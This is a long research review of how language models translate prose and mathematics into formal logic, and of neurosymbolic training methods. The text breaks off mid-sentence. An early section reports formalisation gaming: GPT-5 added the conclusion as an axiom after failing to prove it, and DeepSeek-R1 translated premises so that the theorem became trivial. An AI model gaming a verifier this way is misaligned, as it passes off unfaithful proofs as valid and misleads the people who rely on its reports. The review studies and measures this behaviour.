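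Kim and colleagues describe a problem in which one premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule that links Tokyo to those Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, failed to prove the conclusion and then added the conclusion itself as an axiom. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the Olympics rather than the place, which made the premise and conclusion the same formula. Its written reasoning included the observation that this reading would make the theorem trivial.

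The missing rule is hard to state. Kim and colleagues suggest, in effect, that whoever won the most medals at a place won the most at an event held there. This fails for Tokyo, which also hosted the 1964 Games, where the Soviet Union won more medals than the United States. A safe version would have to mention dates.

### Do models bend the premises to get a proof?

Kim and colleagues ran both models three times on 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a set of problems that take three to five steps. The models wrote the premises as axioms in Lean, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formal proof), and then tried to prove the conclusion or its negation. A model that writes its own axioms can prove any conclusion by writing axioms that imply it. Kim and colleagues call it formalisation gaming when an unfaithful translation allows a proof that a faithful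 one would not.

When the models wrote axioms and proof in a single pass, 87–99% of the outputs compiled in Lean. Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. In some runs they told the models which answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. Even then, models told to prove the wrong answer mostly reported failure.

Claude Opus 4.5, acting as a judge, examined 124 wrong answers from the single-pass runs and rated the translation as faithful in 95 of them. A valid proof from a faithful translation can't reach a wrong answer, so most of the 95 cases must involve a wrong reference answer, an ambiguous or contradictory problem, or a mistranslation that the judge missed. The judge did miss some mistranslations, including one in which DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores.

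In another experiment, Kim and colleagues separated formalising from proving. One call to the model produced the axioms and the theorem, and a second call had to supply the proof without changing them. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 attempts. Of the 105 additions the team examined, 59 assumed the conclusion, 17 added common knowledge, 13 had no basis and 12 created a contradiction, from which anything follows. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after trying and failing to prove the theorem without them. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms, but it made its mistakes in the first stage, where comparing the two stages can't reveal them.

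This set-up encouraged the model to invent axioms, since the second call could not send faulty ones back for correction. GPT-5 didn't always rely on the resulting proofs. In the Olympic example, it answered "uncertain" even though Lean had accepted its proof. Still, the share of definite answers that were correct fell from 94–98% in ordinary single-pass work to 70–91% with the separation. Invented axioms are easy to catch by comparing the two versions of the file, and they can't arise in an ordinary solver pipeline because the solver can't add premises. Mistranslated premises are the more serious problem for such pipelines.

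### Errors in FOLIO itself

FOLIO is the main benchmark for translation into first-order logic. Experts wrote its formulas, and its creators used a theorem prover to filter out problems whose formulas did not give the intended answer. For *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers trained in logic checked 275 entries from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, a dataset that GPT-4 generated. They found that 42.5% of the FOLIO formulas and 42% of the MALLS formulas were wrong. About a tenth of the FOLIO entries had syntax errors, such as mismatched parentheses, and another 32% were well formed but had the wrong meaning. The reviewers also judged 17.8% of the FOLIO sentences and 51% of the MALLS sentences ambiguous. They initially disagreed on whether a formula was correct in 7–9% of cases, so the exact error rates depend on judgement, but the errors are too common for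 this to matter much.

The scores of three language models rose by 11 to 23 percentage points with the corrected datasets. Gemma 4 31B, the best of them, went from 50.9% to 74.2% on FOLIO. Some of this gain comes from the corrected vocabulary the models also received, rather than from fairer marking.

The audit also changed 17 of FOLIO's answer labels. Brunello and colleagues give this as 8.4%, which fits the 203 problems that Kim and colleagues used, not the 275 entries. Kim and colleagues separately found eight faulty problems, seven of them with contradictory premises. In one story, James both works and doesn't work in the lab. In the eighth problem, the premises place Beijing in northern China, and the question is whether it is in southern China. The label is "uncertain", but Kim and colleagues think it should be "false". Strictly, "uncertain" is correct unless a premise rules out a city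 being in both regions, so which problems count as errors depends on how much common knowledge one allows.

The trials described earlier compared answers with labels, so the faulty labels affected their scores but the faulty formulas didn't. Differences of a few points on the uncorrected version of FOLIO therefore mean little. Canoğlu and Qara's trial is less affected because it left out problems with known errors.

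As a control, the reviewers checked 213 translations from the Grade Grinder Corpus, a collection of textbook exercises about a small world of blocks, and found no errors. An automatic grader had already checked these translations, and the exercises use a small, fixed vocabulary. Reference formulas can be reliable under these conditions, which everyday prose doesn't meet.

### Rapid progress in mathematics

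Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, asked models to express 227 statements from university textbooks in Lean, without proving them. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two model judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. On 59 outputs from another system, this rule matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers in 54 cases. Only GPT-5.2 judged the output of the newest translators.

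| Translator | Compiled | Accepted | Rejected after compiling | Real errors among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 54 | 45 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 with tools | 198 | 131 | 67 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 214 | 189 | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 218 | 189 | 29 | 3 |

GPT-5.2, as the only judge, accepted 21% of the statements from one-shot GPT-5.2 and 83% from each of the two newer models. Most of the increase came from better command of Lean. GPT-5.2 rarely produced a statement that compiled, but the judge accepted 87% of those that did, about the same share as for the newer models. Faithfulness also improved, with known errors (last column) falling from 7 of 54 compiling statements to 1 of 214 for GPT-6 Astra and 3 of 218 for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 probably got the easier statements to compile, in which case the true improvement in faithfulness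 is larger.

The last two error counts are minimums, because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the rejected ones, and in a test against human labels they missed about one error in six. The textbooks are also public, so the statements may have been in the models' training data. Even so, these error rates are much lower than those in FOLIO's expert-written formulas.

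The row for GPT-5.2 with tools shows a risk of repairing a translation until it compiles, as many solver pipelines do. Access to Lean's error messages raised the share of statements that compiled by 49 percentage points on average, but nearly half of that gain came from statements that the judges rejected. One source statement was that a nonempty set of square matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. The model's translation compiled but is false, because Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but lacks the identity.

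### Does the progress extend to ordinary prose?

Some skill at translating mathematics into logic probably carries over to ordinary language, because quantifiers and scope work the same way in a sentence about students as in one about matrices. On unambiguous sentences, Gemma 4 31B matched the corrected formula for 82.7% of FOLIO entries and 93.9% of MALLS entries when it was given the vocabulary. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, found that o3-mini and two Qwen3 models performed strongly under a new test design. It attributed earlier, conflicting results partly to how researchers had tested the models.

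Errors add up over a whole problem, though, as they do with long lists of constraints. If 82.7% of sentences are translated correctly and errors are independent, all six formulas in a problem with five premises and a conclusion would be correct only about 32% of the time. Stronger models than Gemma should do better, but none of these audits tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 on everyday English.

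Mathematics also has advantages over ordinary prose, because Lean's library supplies a shared vocabulary with exact definitions and textbooks state most of their assumptions. A translator of prose has to invent a vocabulary and keep it consistent. Kim and colleagues found that the same model could translate "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a claim about someone in one run and about everyone in another. According to Brunello and colleagues' survey, almost no systems reliably formalise whole collections of everyday specifications.

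The best evidence on unstated context also comes from mathematics. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) had models judge pairs of textbook statements and Lean translations. In one pair, the textbook states a result about a vector space, and an earlier chapter explains that the numbers involved may be real or complex. The Lean version covers only complex numbers. Without the earlier chapter, a reader can't tell whether this restriction is a mistake.

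Feng and colleagues collected 85 pairs that become undecidable in this way when the context is missing. GPT-6 Astra labelled only 28.2% of them as undecidable. When the context was restored to support one reading or the other, it classified both versions correctly 96.9% of the time. The model can therefore apply either reading, but it usually picks one without indicating that there was a choice. Ordinary prose leaves far more unstated than a textbook does, so these unstated choices are likely to be a bigger problem there.

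### Measuring faithfulness, and what each method misses

The test that takes the least work uses entailment labels. A solver derives an answer from the formulas, and the tester compares it with the known label. This requires no reference formulas, but wrong formulas can give the right answer, as in the introductory example where everything was a barking dog. Formulas that are too weak to prove anything also get credit on some problems, because they always lead to "uncertain", which is the correct label for about a third of the FOLIO problems that Kim and colleagues used.

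Back-translation also needs no labels. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applies it to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. A model formalises a rule, translates the formula back into English and formalises that English again. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. When a separate language model compared the original rules with the back-translated English, the rules that failed the check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as the rules that passed.

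The equivalence check does not use the original sentence after the first step. Suppose the model mistranslates "Every student passed some exam" as a claim about one particular exam. An accurate back-translation would be "There is an exam that every student passed", which translates into the same wrong formula. If the later steps were perfect, the check would never catch an error in the first step. It works to the extent that sentences that are hard to translate the first time are also hard the second time. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient for a correct translation.

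Adding errors to correct reasoning can test whether a translator preserves mistakes. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) pairs 12,784 correct steps of mathematical reasoning with a false version of each. A faithful translator should turn the correct step into a provable statement and the false one into a refutable statement. In one pair, the correct step derives 45 from 3ˣ = 5, and the false version derives 51. The translator Kimina treated x as a real number in the correct version but as a whole number in the false one. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is impossible and the false claim becomes provable.

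Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. They found it more often in four models specialised in translation than in general models such as Claude Opus 4.7. Among the specialised models, the one that translated correct steps best also corrected the most errors. In methods like Canoğlu and Qara's, a prover checks a model's reasoning one step at a time, so if the translator repairs a false step, the prover will accept it.

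This test can't detect a change of meaning that doesn't affect whether a step is true or false. Cornish and colleagues point out that a translator could get a perfect score by turning every correct step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1.

In the workshop paper *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) go further by testing what a formula implies and what implies it. For "Every student passed some exam", one suitable probe is "If Ana is a student, she passed an exam". They report that the method caught 89.6% of unfaithful translations of mathematical statements, with 3.0% false alarms, while a model judge caught 63.3%. The comparison favours their method because they designed the probes around the same four types of error that they used to classify the benchmark's errors. A model also generates and translates the probes, so the method can miss a misreading that affects both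 the formula and the probes. They acknowledge that it can also miss what they call convention drift, where two statements follow different notational conventions but give the same result on every probe.

Model judges compare the text and the formula directly, so they can in principle catch any kind of error. How much a rejection means depends on how good the translator is. Let e be the share of translations that are unfaithful, f the share of faithful ones that the judge wrongly rejects, and m the share of unfaithful ones that it wrongly accepts. Then the share of rejections that are real errors is

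e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

A judge that is useful for checking a weak translator can be nearly useless for checking a strong one, because a larger share of its rejections are mistaken. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of the rejections are real errors, but if only 1% are unfaithful, 8% are. This would explain why only 4 of the judge's 54 rejections of translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were real errors.

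FOLIO is at the other extreme, with Gemma wrongly flagging only about 3% of its correct formulas. Because 42.5% of the formulas are wrong, more than 90% of the flags would be real errors even if Gemma missed half of the bad formulas. Brunello and colleagues used the flags to direct human reviewers, who could then bring the dataset to 90% accuracy by reviewing fewer than 20% of the entries, instead of more than 76% without guidance.

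A judge can also reach the right verdict without finding every defect. Feng and colleagues had models mark which phrases of a text and its translation correspond, and which of these pairs differ in meaning. GPT-6 Astra's overall verdicts were right 93.1% of the time, averaged over faithful and unfaithful translations. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective translations, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. The task is strict, since a model has to mark roughly the same phrases as the human annotators. Still, fixing only the defects that the judge reports will often leave the translation wrong.

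### Logics for defaults and uncertainty

Some translations are unfaithful because of the limits of the target language. First-order logic cannot directly express "dogs bark" as a rule that tolerates exceptions, and it has no degrees of belief.

Answer-set programming handles exceptions. A program might contain a rule and a fact:

barks(X) :- dog(X), not silent(X).

dog(rex).

The sign ":-" means "if", and "not silent(X)" holds whenever the program can't derive that X is silent. The solver concludes that Rex barks. If someone adds the fact silent(rex), the solver no longer draws this conclusion, and no contradiction arises.

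The drawback of default rules is that the program treats missing information as if it were evidence. It concludes that Rex barks because nothing indicates otherwise, which suits casual conversation but not a question about what strictly follows. Defaults can also conflict. In a classic example, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Richard Nixon was both. A program with both defaults has two answer sets, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he isn't, and the designer has to decide what the system should report.

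Translation also becomes harder in one respect, because the translator has to distinguish rules that have exceptions from rules that don't, even when the sentences have the same grammar. "Dogs bark" has exceptions, for example, but "dogs are mammals" doesn't. A translation can now be unfaithful by confusing the two kinds of rule.

Narsese is the language of the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), which is designed to reason with incomplete knowledge and limited computing time. A Narsese statement can have a frequency, which is the share of the evidence that supports it, and a confidence, which grows with the amount of evidence. If nine of ten observed dogs barked, "dogs bark" has a frequency of 0.9.

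Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, converted 1,000 ProverQA problems into Narsese by applying fixed rules to the first-order formulas that came with the problems. Some of these rules change the meaning. For example, "if A, then B or C" becomes two statements, "if A, then B" and "if A, then C", so "every pet is a cat or a dog" would become "every pet is a cat" and "every pet is a dog".

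Gabriel and Wang answer "true" if a claim's frequency is at least 0.50, "false" if it is at most 0.05, and "uncertain" otherwise. A claim with equal evidence for and against it therefore counts as true, and the amount of evidence does not affect the answer. They kept only problems for which this answer matched the original label. This is the entailment-label test again, which a formula can pass even if it is too strong.

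ProverQA's labels also come from classical logic, in which "uncertain" means only that neither the claim nor its negation is provable, so the benchmark can't be used to test whether graded evidence helps. The one model that Gabriel and Wang trained predicts the label directly from the English text and writes no Narsese. None of the audits described above covers answer-set programs or Narsese, so it is unclear whether these languages make translations more faithful or just give the translator more chances to make mistakes.

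## Training experiments on learning from less data

Solver pipelines apply logic to the output of a trained language model. Logic can also guide the training, and advocates hope that a network trained this way will need fewer examples because it doesn't have to learn what a rule already supplies. An untrained network could learn any of a huge number of functions. Each training example is evidence against some of them, and a rule can exclude many before training starts.

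In a standard test of this idea, a system sees pictures of two handwritten digits and has to give their sum. The training examples include only the sum, not the digits. An ordinary network has to learn the answer for each of the 100 possible pairs of digits. If the system already contains the rule for addition, its network only has to learn to recognise ten digits. Similarly, a system for text that contains the rule that a brother's daughter is a niece only has to recognise brothers and daughters.

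The argument depends on the rule being correct. Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly strict constraints can lower performance, because they may exclude the function the network should learn.

If rules can replace training examples, adding rules to a network should improve its accuracy more when the training set is smaller. A comparison of the network with and without rules is fair only if both versions start from the same pretraining and see the same data, including any unlabelled examples.

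### Semantic loss: a penalty for breaking a rule

In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) turned logical rules into a penalty that training can reduce. The network assigns a probability to each of several statements. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds, assuming each statement is independently true with its assigned probability.

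Suppose a network labels the word "Whitingham" in a sentence about someone's birthplace, and the rule is that a word carries exactly one of three labels. The network gives "location" a probability of 0.6, "person" 0.3 and "other" 0.2. There are three ways to satisfy the rule:

Location only: 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336

Person only: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096

Other only: 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056

The rule therefore holds with probability 0.488, and the loss is −ln 0.488, or about 0.72. If the network becomes more confident and assigns the labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the loss falls to about 0.20.

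The calculation doesn't use the correct label, so a network can also learn from unlabelled text. But the loss would be just as low if the network wrongly gave 0.9 to "person". The rule only pushes the network towards a definite answer, so the network still needs labelled examples to learn which answer is correct.

Rules about language can also encode which kinds of entities a relation connects. In *Semantic Loss Application to Entity Relation Recognition*, Pagolu (2020) added a loss term based on the facts that a killing involves two people and that a birthplace links a person to a location. Pagolu reported that, on a dataset of only 928 sentences, models with the extra loss scored higher and needed fewer passes through the data. A gain on one small dataset doesn't show how the benefit changes with dataset size.

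### Logic Tensor Networks: graded truth values

Logic Tensor Networks use graded truth values, so a statement like "if Rex is a dog, then Rex barks" can be half true. Hamilton and colleagues describe the method as turning the symbols of first-order logic into arrays of numbers and reasoning by calculating with them. Rex becomes a vector, and "is a dog" becomes a function that maps this vector to a value between 0 and 1. A statement about all dogs gets a combined value, such as an average over the dogs in the training data. Training adjusts the vectors and functions to make the rules as true as possible.

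Xu and colleagues criticize graded logics because they can give different values to two formulas with the same logical meaning. In Łukasiewicz's logic, "A or B" has the value A + B, capped at 1, and "A and B" has the value A + B − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The rule for the three labels above can be written as "at least one label applies, and no two apply together". With the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, every part of this version has the value 1, so the rule counts as completely satisfied and training has nothing to correct. The same rule can be written by joining the three permitted cases with "or", but that version has the value 0.1. Semantic loss is 0.72 for both versions.

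### DeepProbLog and Scallop: probabilistic logic programs

DeepProbLog and Scallop keep the rules as a program that runs on the network's output. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) gives the rule for adding two digits in one line:

addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2.

The network estimates how likely each picture is to show each digit. If the correct sum is 8, the program adds up the probabilities of the nine pairs that give 8, from 0 and 8 to 8 and 0. Training adjusts the network to raise this total. Over many examples, the network learns to recognise single digits, although nobody has labelled the individual pictures.

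*Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to stories about families. Suppose a language model reads that Dorothy went to her brother Rich's birthday party, and gives "Rich is Dorothy's brother" a probability of 0.9 and "Anne is Rich's daughter" a probability of 0.8. A brother's daughter is a niece, so Anne is Dorothy's niece with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If "niece" is the correct answer, training raises both of the original probabilities. The language model learns to recognise brothers and daughters from examples that label only the final relation, which saves annotating every sentence.

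Exact calculation becomes very slow when an answer has many possible derivations, so Scallop keeps only the most probable ones. Both systems retain their rules after training. According to the survey *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), users can therefore change or extend the rules without retraining. With semantic loss, adding a rule requires retraining.

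### Accuracy as the training set shrinks

The DeepProbLog experiments compared the system with a plain network on digit sums. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training pairs | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5 | 97.2 |
| 3,000 | 78.3 | 92.2 |
| 300 | 23.6 | 67.2 |

With 3,000 pairs, DeepProbLog nearly matched the plain network trained on 30,000. Its result for 300 pairs is less reliable, since the standard deviation between runs was 25 percentage points. On sums of two-digit numbers, DeepProbLog reached 72.7% accuracy with 150 examples, while the plain network reached 0.8%. The rule also made the system less sensitive to bad labels. When random numbers replaced 60% of the sums in the single-digit experiment, DeepProbLog's accuracy was 92.9% and the plain network's was 52.7%.

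Sometimes the rule doesn't determine what the symbols mean, a problem known as a reasoning shortcut. In one experiment, a network had to learn which side of a coin was heads from pictures of two coins labelled only "same" or "different". It learned the intended meaning in 11% of runs. Adding ten examples that also labelled one of the coins raised this to 92%. A few direct labels can therefore help a lot even when the rules are correct.

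The closest of these experiments to a language task used short arithmetic word problems. DeepProbLog trained on 300 of them and reached up to 96.5% accuracy. But the program received the three numbers in each problem and already contained the outline of the solution, so the network only had to choose the operations and the order of the numbers. An earlier hybrid system did about as well (96%).

Semantic loss also seems, at first sight, to save a great deal of data. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise single handwritten digits. Semantic loss raised its accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4% with 100 labelled images, from 94.3% to 98.8% with 1,000, and by only 0.02 points with all the labels. On pictures of clothing, it added 17 points with 100 labels and nothing with the full set. In both tests the gain shrank as labels were added, as the argument predicts.

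However, the version with semantic loss also learned from thousands of unlabelled images, which the plain network did not use. Xu and colleagues also tested a penalty that rewards confident predictions and uses no logical formula. With 100 labels, it reached 96.3%, so most of the gain came from using unlabelled images to make predictions more confident. Ladder networks, an existing method that also uses unlabelled images but no logic, scored 98.9%. The experiment with 100 labels tests only the simplest rule, and Xu and colleagues argued that the confidence penalty does not obviously extend to complicated rules, such as the requirement that an output form a valid path.

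Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), an outside group, tested Scallop more broadly in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*. They compared a plain network with a Scallop system that used the same kind of image-processing network, training both on 5%, 10%, 25% and all of the data. Each cell gives the plain network's accuracy first and Scallop's second, in per cent.

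| Task | 5% of data | 10% | 25% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three digits | 17.8 / 91.7 | 27.9 / 94.5 | 93.1 / 96.4 | 97.5 / 97.8 |
| How many of three digits are a 3 or a 4 | 93.0 / 95.0 | 96.0 / 96.8 | 97.8 / 97.8 | 98.8 / 98.7 |
| Ten kinds of animal and vehicle | 41.1 / 30.1 | 50.1 / 41.5 | 58.8 / 51.6 | 77.2 / 71.3 |

The rules helped enormously with sums and slightly with counting, but made recognition of animals and vehicles worse. For the recognition task, the researchers described each class by features such as "is transportation" and "has wheels". Aeroplanes have wheels, but a photograph of one in flight may not show them, so the network has to learn to predict a feature that isn't visible.

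Richards and colleagues also tested Scallop on single spoken words, using a program that spelled out each word as a sequence of speech sounds. This was their closest task to language, and Scallop did not reduce the amount of training data needed. They concluded that such reductions typically appear only when the task involves known logical operations and some answers are much rarer than others. Adding several digits is one such task, because very small and very large totals are rare.

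Even with the right rules, results also depend on the training method. *Scallop* (2023) compares systems that read handwritten formulas. With a quarter of the training data, Scallop's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.0%. The comparison also includes a rival hybrid, NGS, trained with different methods. With one method, its accuracy fell from 71.7% to 5.1%, and with another it fell from 98.5% to 93.3%.

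Most of this evidence comes from tasks involving digits, and that has been slow to change. *DeepProofLog* (2025) still calls digit addition a popular benchmark and uses it for one of its two sets of experiments.

### Two early results that involve language

The best-known claim about data savings comes from *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019), which describes a system that answers questions about pictures. A network translates each question into a small program. For "How many cubes are behind the sphere?", the program finds the sphere, selects the cubes behind it and counts them. The system learned what words such as "cube" and "red" mean from only pictures, questions and answers.

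With a tenth of the training images, the system answered 98.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.4% for the best purely neural system. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) gives this lead as 14%, but the original figures put it at 30.5 points. With all the images, the system scored 99.2% and its best competitor 99.1%. It also learned new words quickly. After training on images without purple objects, it needed 100 more images to reach 93.9% accuracy on scenes that contained them, which was about five to six points higher than the accuracy of two neural systems.

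Mao and colleagues supplied much of the solution themselves. They designed the programming language, wrote the code for operations such as filtering and comparing, and ordered the training lessons from single objects to complicated scenes. The pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders were computer-generated, as were the questions. The part of the system that finds objects had already been trained on 4,000 generated pictures with every object's position marked, and the 10% figure does not include these. On ordinary photographs, the system was only about as accurate as the neural baselines. Its success is good evidence that programming the reasoning steps saves data when those steps are known and the scenes are simple.

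Kimura, Ono and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with First-Order Logic*, trained an agent to play text adventures. Reinforcement learning usually needs many trials, so learning from less data here means playing fewer games. Their agent turned each scene description into logical facts and added word meanings from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday concepts. It then used a Logical Neural Network to learn rules for choosing commands. The network's units stand for parts of logical formulas, such as "and" or "not", and training adjusts how much each part counts, so people can read the trained network as a set of rules.

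The agent learned significantly faster than other neurosymbolic methods, but that comparison doesn't show how much training the logic saves over a plain neural network. However, *Reinforcement Learning with External Knowledge by using Logical Neural Networks* (2021) describes an earlier version that also learned faster than a baseline. The games came from TextWorld, which the same group describes in *LOA* (2021) as a miniature version of a real language environment.

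### Logic in the training of language models

Semantic loss is difficult to apply to a language model because each word depends on the words before it, and there are far too many possible texts to add up their probabilities. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) avoids the problem by having the model write a text and calculating the penalty only for texts close to it. This made GPT-2 less likely to produce toxic language, but it does not show that the method lets a model learn from less data.

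*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) comes closer to testing data savings. It fine-tunes pretrained models on facts and rules that connect them. For example, if a model learns that an albatross is a bird, a rule that all birds are animals lets the loss also correct its belief about whether an albatross is an animal. The method helped most when training included only 5–10% of the facts, which agrees with the argument that rules matter most when examples are scarce. Here, the models with and without rules had the same pretraining.

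Another approach puts the rules into the training text. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained language models on strings of matching brackets, a stage they called pre-pretraining, and then on ordinary English. In their most successful artificial language, every bracket that opens must close, but pairs may cross, as in ([{])}. To predict such strings, a model has to keep track of which brackets are still open. It has to do something similar with English sentences such as "the dog that the cats chased barks", where "barks" has to agree with "dog".

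When trained only on English, a model with a billion weights reached a certain error after 1.63 billion tokens (words and word pieces). When trained on the brackets first, it reached the same error after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. Hu and colleagues calculated that each token of brackets replaced about 17 tokens of English.

Hu and colleagues also ran controls with a smaller model. Random strings made it worse, so extra training alone doesn't explain the benefit. Strings that imitated the brackets' short-range statistics without following the rule helped less than the real ones. Beyond a certain point, more brackets slowed the learning of English. The researchers then removed half of the model's attention heads, the parts that relate words to each other. The heads that had mattered for brackets were more useful for English than a random half. This suggests that the model reused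 what it had learned from the brackets.

A larger replication found the benefit much less dependable. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, point out that the 33% saving came from a single training run. They tested six European languages with three model sizes and two tokenizers (programs that divide text into tokens), running each set-up from three random starting points. For the smallest models, pre-pretraining helped in all three runs for 20 of the 48 reported combinations of natural language, artificial language and tokenizer, and hurt in all three for 6. In the other 22, the outcome depended on the random starting point.

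English did best, with consistent gains in seven of its eight combinations. Gains were consistent in 15 of 24 combinations with Llama's tokenizer, but in only 5 of 24 with Gemma's. The researchers wrote each bracket as a number, and Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into separate digits, which may hide the matching pairs.

All of these models trained on very little text for their size. Riazhskykh and colleagues used between 0.7 and 2.6 tokens per weight, while recent open models use at least 20 to 25. An early advantage in grammar could easily disappear with longer training. The finished model also contains no symbolic component, so this work supports the idea that exact rules can make useful training material but provides little evidence about hybrid systems.

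Training on synthetic logic problems is a related idea, but searches in December 2026 found no study that measures how many natural examples such problems replace. The closest is Zhang and colleagues' experiment with family stories, for which crowd workers wrote the sentences and a program generated the family trees and names. The system trained on 10,000 stories that needed two or three facts and was tested on stories that needed up to ten. It beat several baselines by a wide margin on the longer stories, which is evidence that it generalises but not that it needs fewer training stories. Gabriel and Wang propose rewarding a model when the logic it writes runs and gives the right answer, but they give no figure for data savings.

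### What a pretrained model already knows

Most of the large reductions in training data came from comparisons with networks trained from scratch, which few people would now use to build a language system. A pretrained model can often do a new task from instructions and a few examples. On SCAN, 14 worked examples were enough to solve nearly all of the benchmark. If a pretrained model needs only 14 examples, it matters little that a hybrid needs 3,000 and an untrained network needs 30,000.

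During pretraining, these models probably also learned many of the rules that researchers used to write by hand. A model trained on millions of news reports has learned that a birthplace is a location. Adding this rule as a constraint may still prevent an occasional error, but it adds little new information. Rules are more useful when a model can't have learned them from public text, such as a particular company's coding scheme, or when they require exact calculation.

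Defenders of the hybrid approach can answer that a few examples in a prompt are enough only because the model was already pretrained on an enormous amount of data. This matters for languages with little written text and for small models on cheap devices, but less for users who can call an existing model.

Settling the question would require giving a current model the same few examples with and without the rules. The older results only partly fit this design. On the family stories, *Scallop* reports a 25% improvement over baselines that included a fine-tuned GPT-3. Scallop's language model, RoBERTa, was also pretrained, so this comparison is better than those with networks that were not pretrained. But GPT-3 dates from 2020 and did not reason at length before answering, so the result is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

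### The labour of writing rules

Writing rules takes time that people could instead spend labelling examples. DeepProbLog's one-line rule for digit sums clearly saved time. It had roughly the same benefit as 27,000 labelled pairs, which would take 75 hours to label at ten seconds each.

Knowledge about language is usually less compact. For one of their comparisons, Zhang and colleagues wrote 92 rules for combining family relations, such as the rule that a brother's daughter is a niece. At five minutes per rule, this would take nearly eight hours. Someone labeling one story a minute could produce 460 examples in that time, so the rules are worth writing only if they replace more than 460 labeled examples. Their main system instead got its rules by having a language model complete sentences such as "one's brother's daughter is their …". It then adjusted each rule's weight during training, which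 was necessary because even GPT-3 got only 62% of the rules right.

Newer models are much better at this. *An Agentic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Programming* (Nafar, Chigurupati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a task description into a program with logical constraints. In one task, the program answers questions about cause and effect in a text. If it answers that more evaporation means more rain and that more rain means more flooding, it must also answer that more evaporation means more flooding. In a trial with nine people, most programs took 10–15 minutes to create. In an earlier study, people needed about an hour to write just the part that states the concepts and rules.

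Nafar and colleagues also compared the generated concepts and rules with human-written versions. With the GPT-5 setting they chose for speed, 86% were equivalent to the human version, compared with 97% for Kimi K2, a slower open model. A person still has to find the faulty ones, but this is less work than writing them all. The finished programs can also apply the rules to a pretrained model's answers without training the model further. The rules can then make the answers more consistent, but they don't reduce the amount of training data needed, since this use requires no further training.

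*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) had language models write rules for a range of tasks and used those rules for semantic loss. Even when the rules were equivalent to the correct ones, the average F1 score changed by at most 0.02. The gains were concentrated in tasks with many constraints, such as sudoku, where the score rose by 0.11 to 0.15. One likely reason for the small average change is that the networks had already learned from their labelled examples to avoid most forbidden combinations.

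## What theory says about guarantees and cost

Rules can reduce the number of training examples a network needs, but a network can satisfy a correct rule on every example, however much data it sees, and still attach the wrong meanings to its symbols. Calculating the exact probability that a rule holds can also take too long to be practical. Mathematical results show when these problems arise and what is needed to avoid them.

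### Reasoning shortcuts as a problem of identifiability

DeepProbLog's failure to learn which side of a coin was heads is an example of a reasoning shortcut. Statisticians would call the underlying problem a lack of identifiability. Something is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it, but here the rules and labels allow several meanings for the symbols.

In a minimal example from Marra and colleagues, a network labels three pictures of digits, and the only feedback is that the first two labels must add up to the third. Labelling every picture 0 satisfies this rule, because 0 + 0 = 0.

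Some algebra shows how many solutions there are. Suppose the network reads each picture separately and gives every picture of the digit d the same label, f(d). The rule then requires

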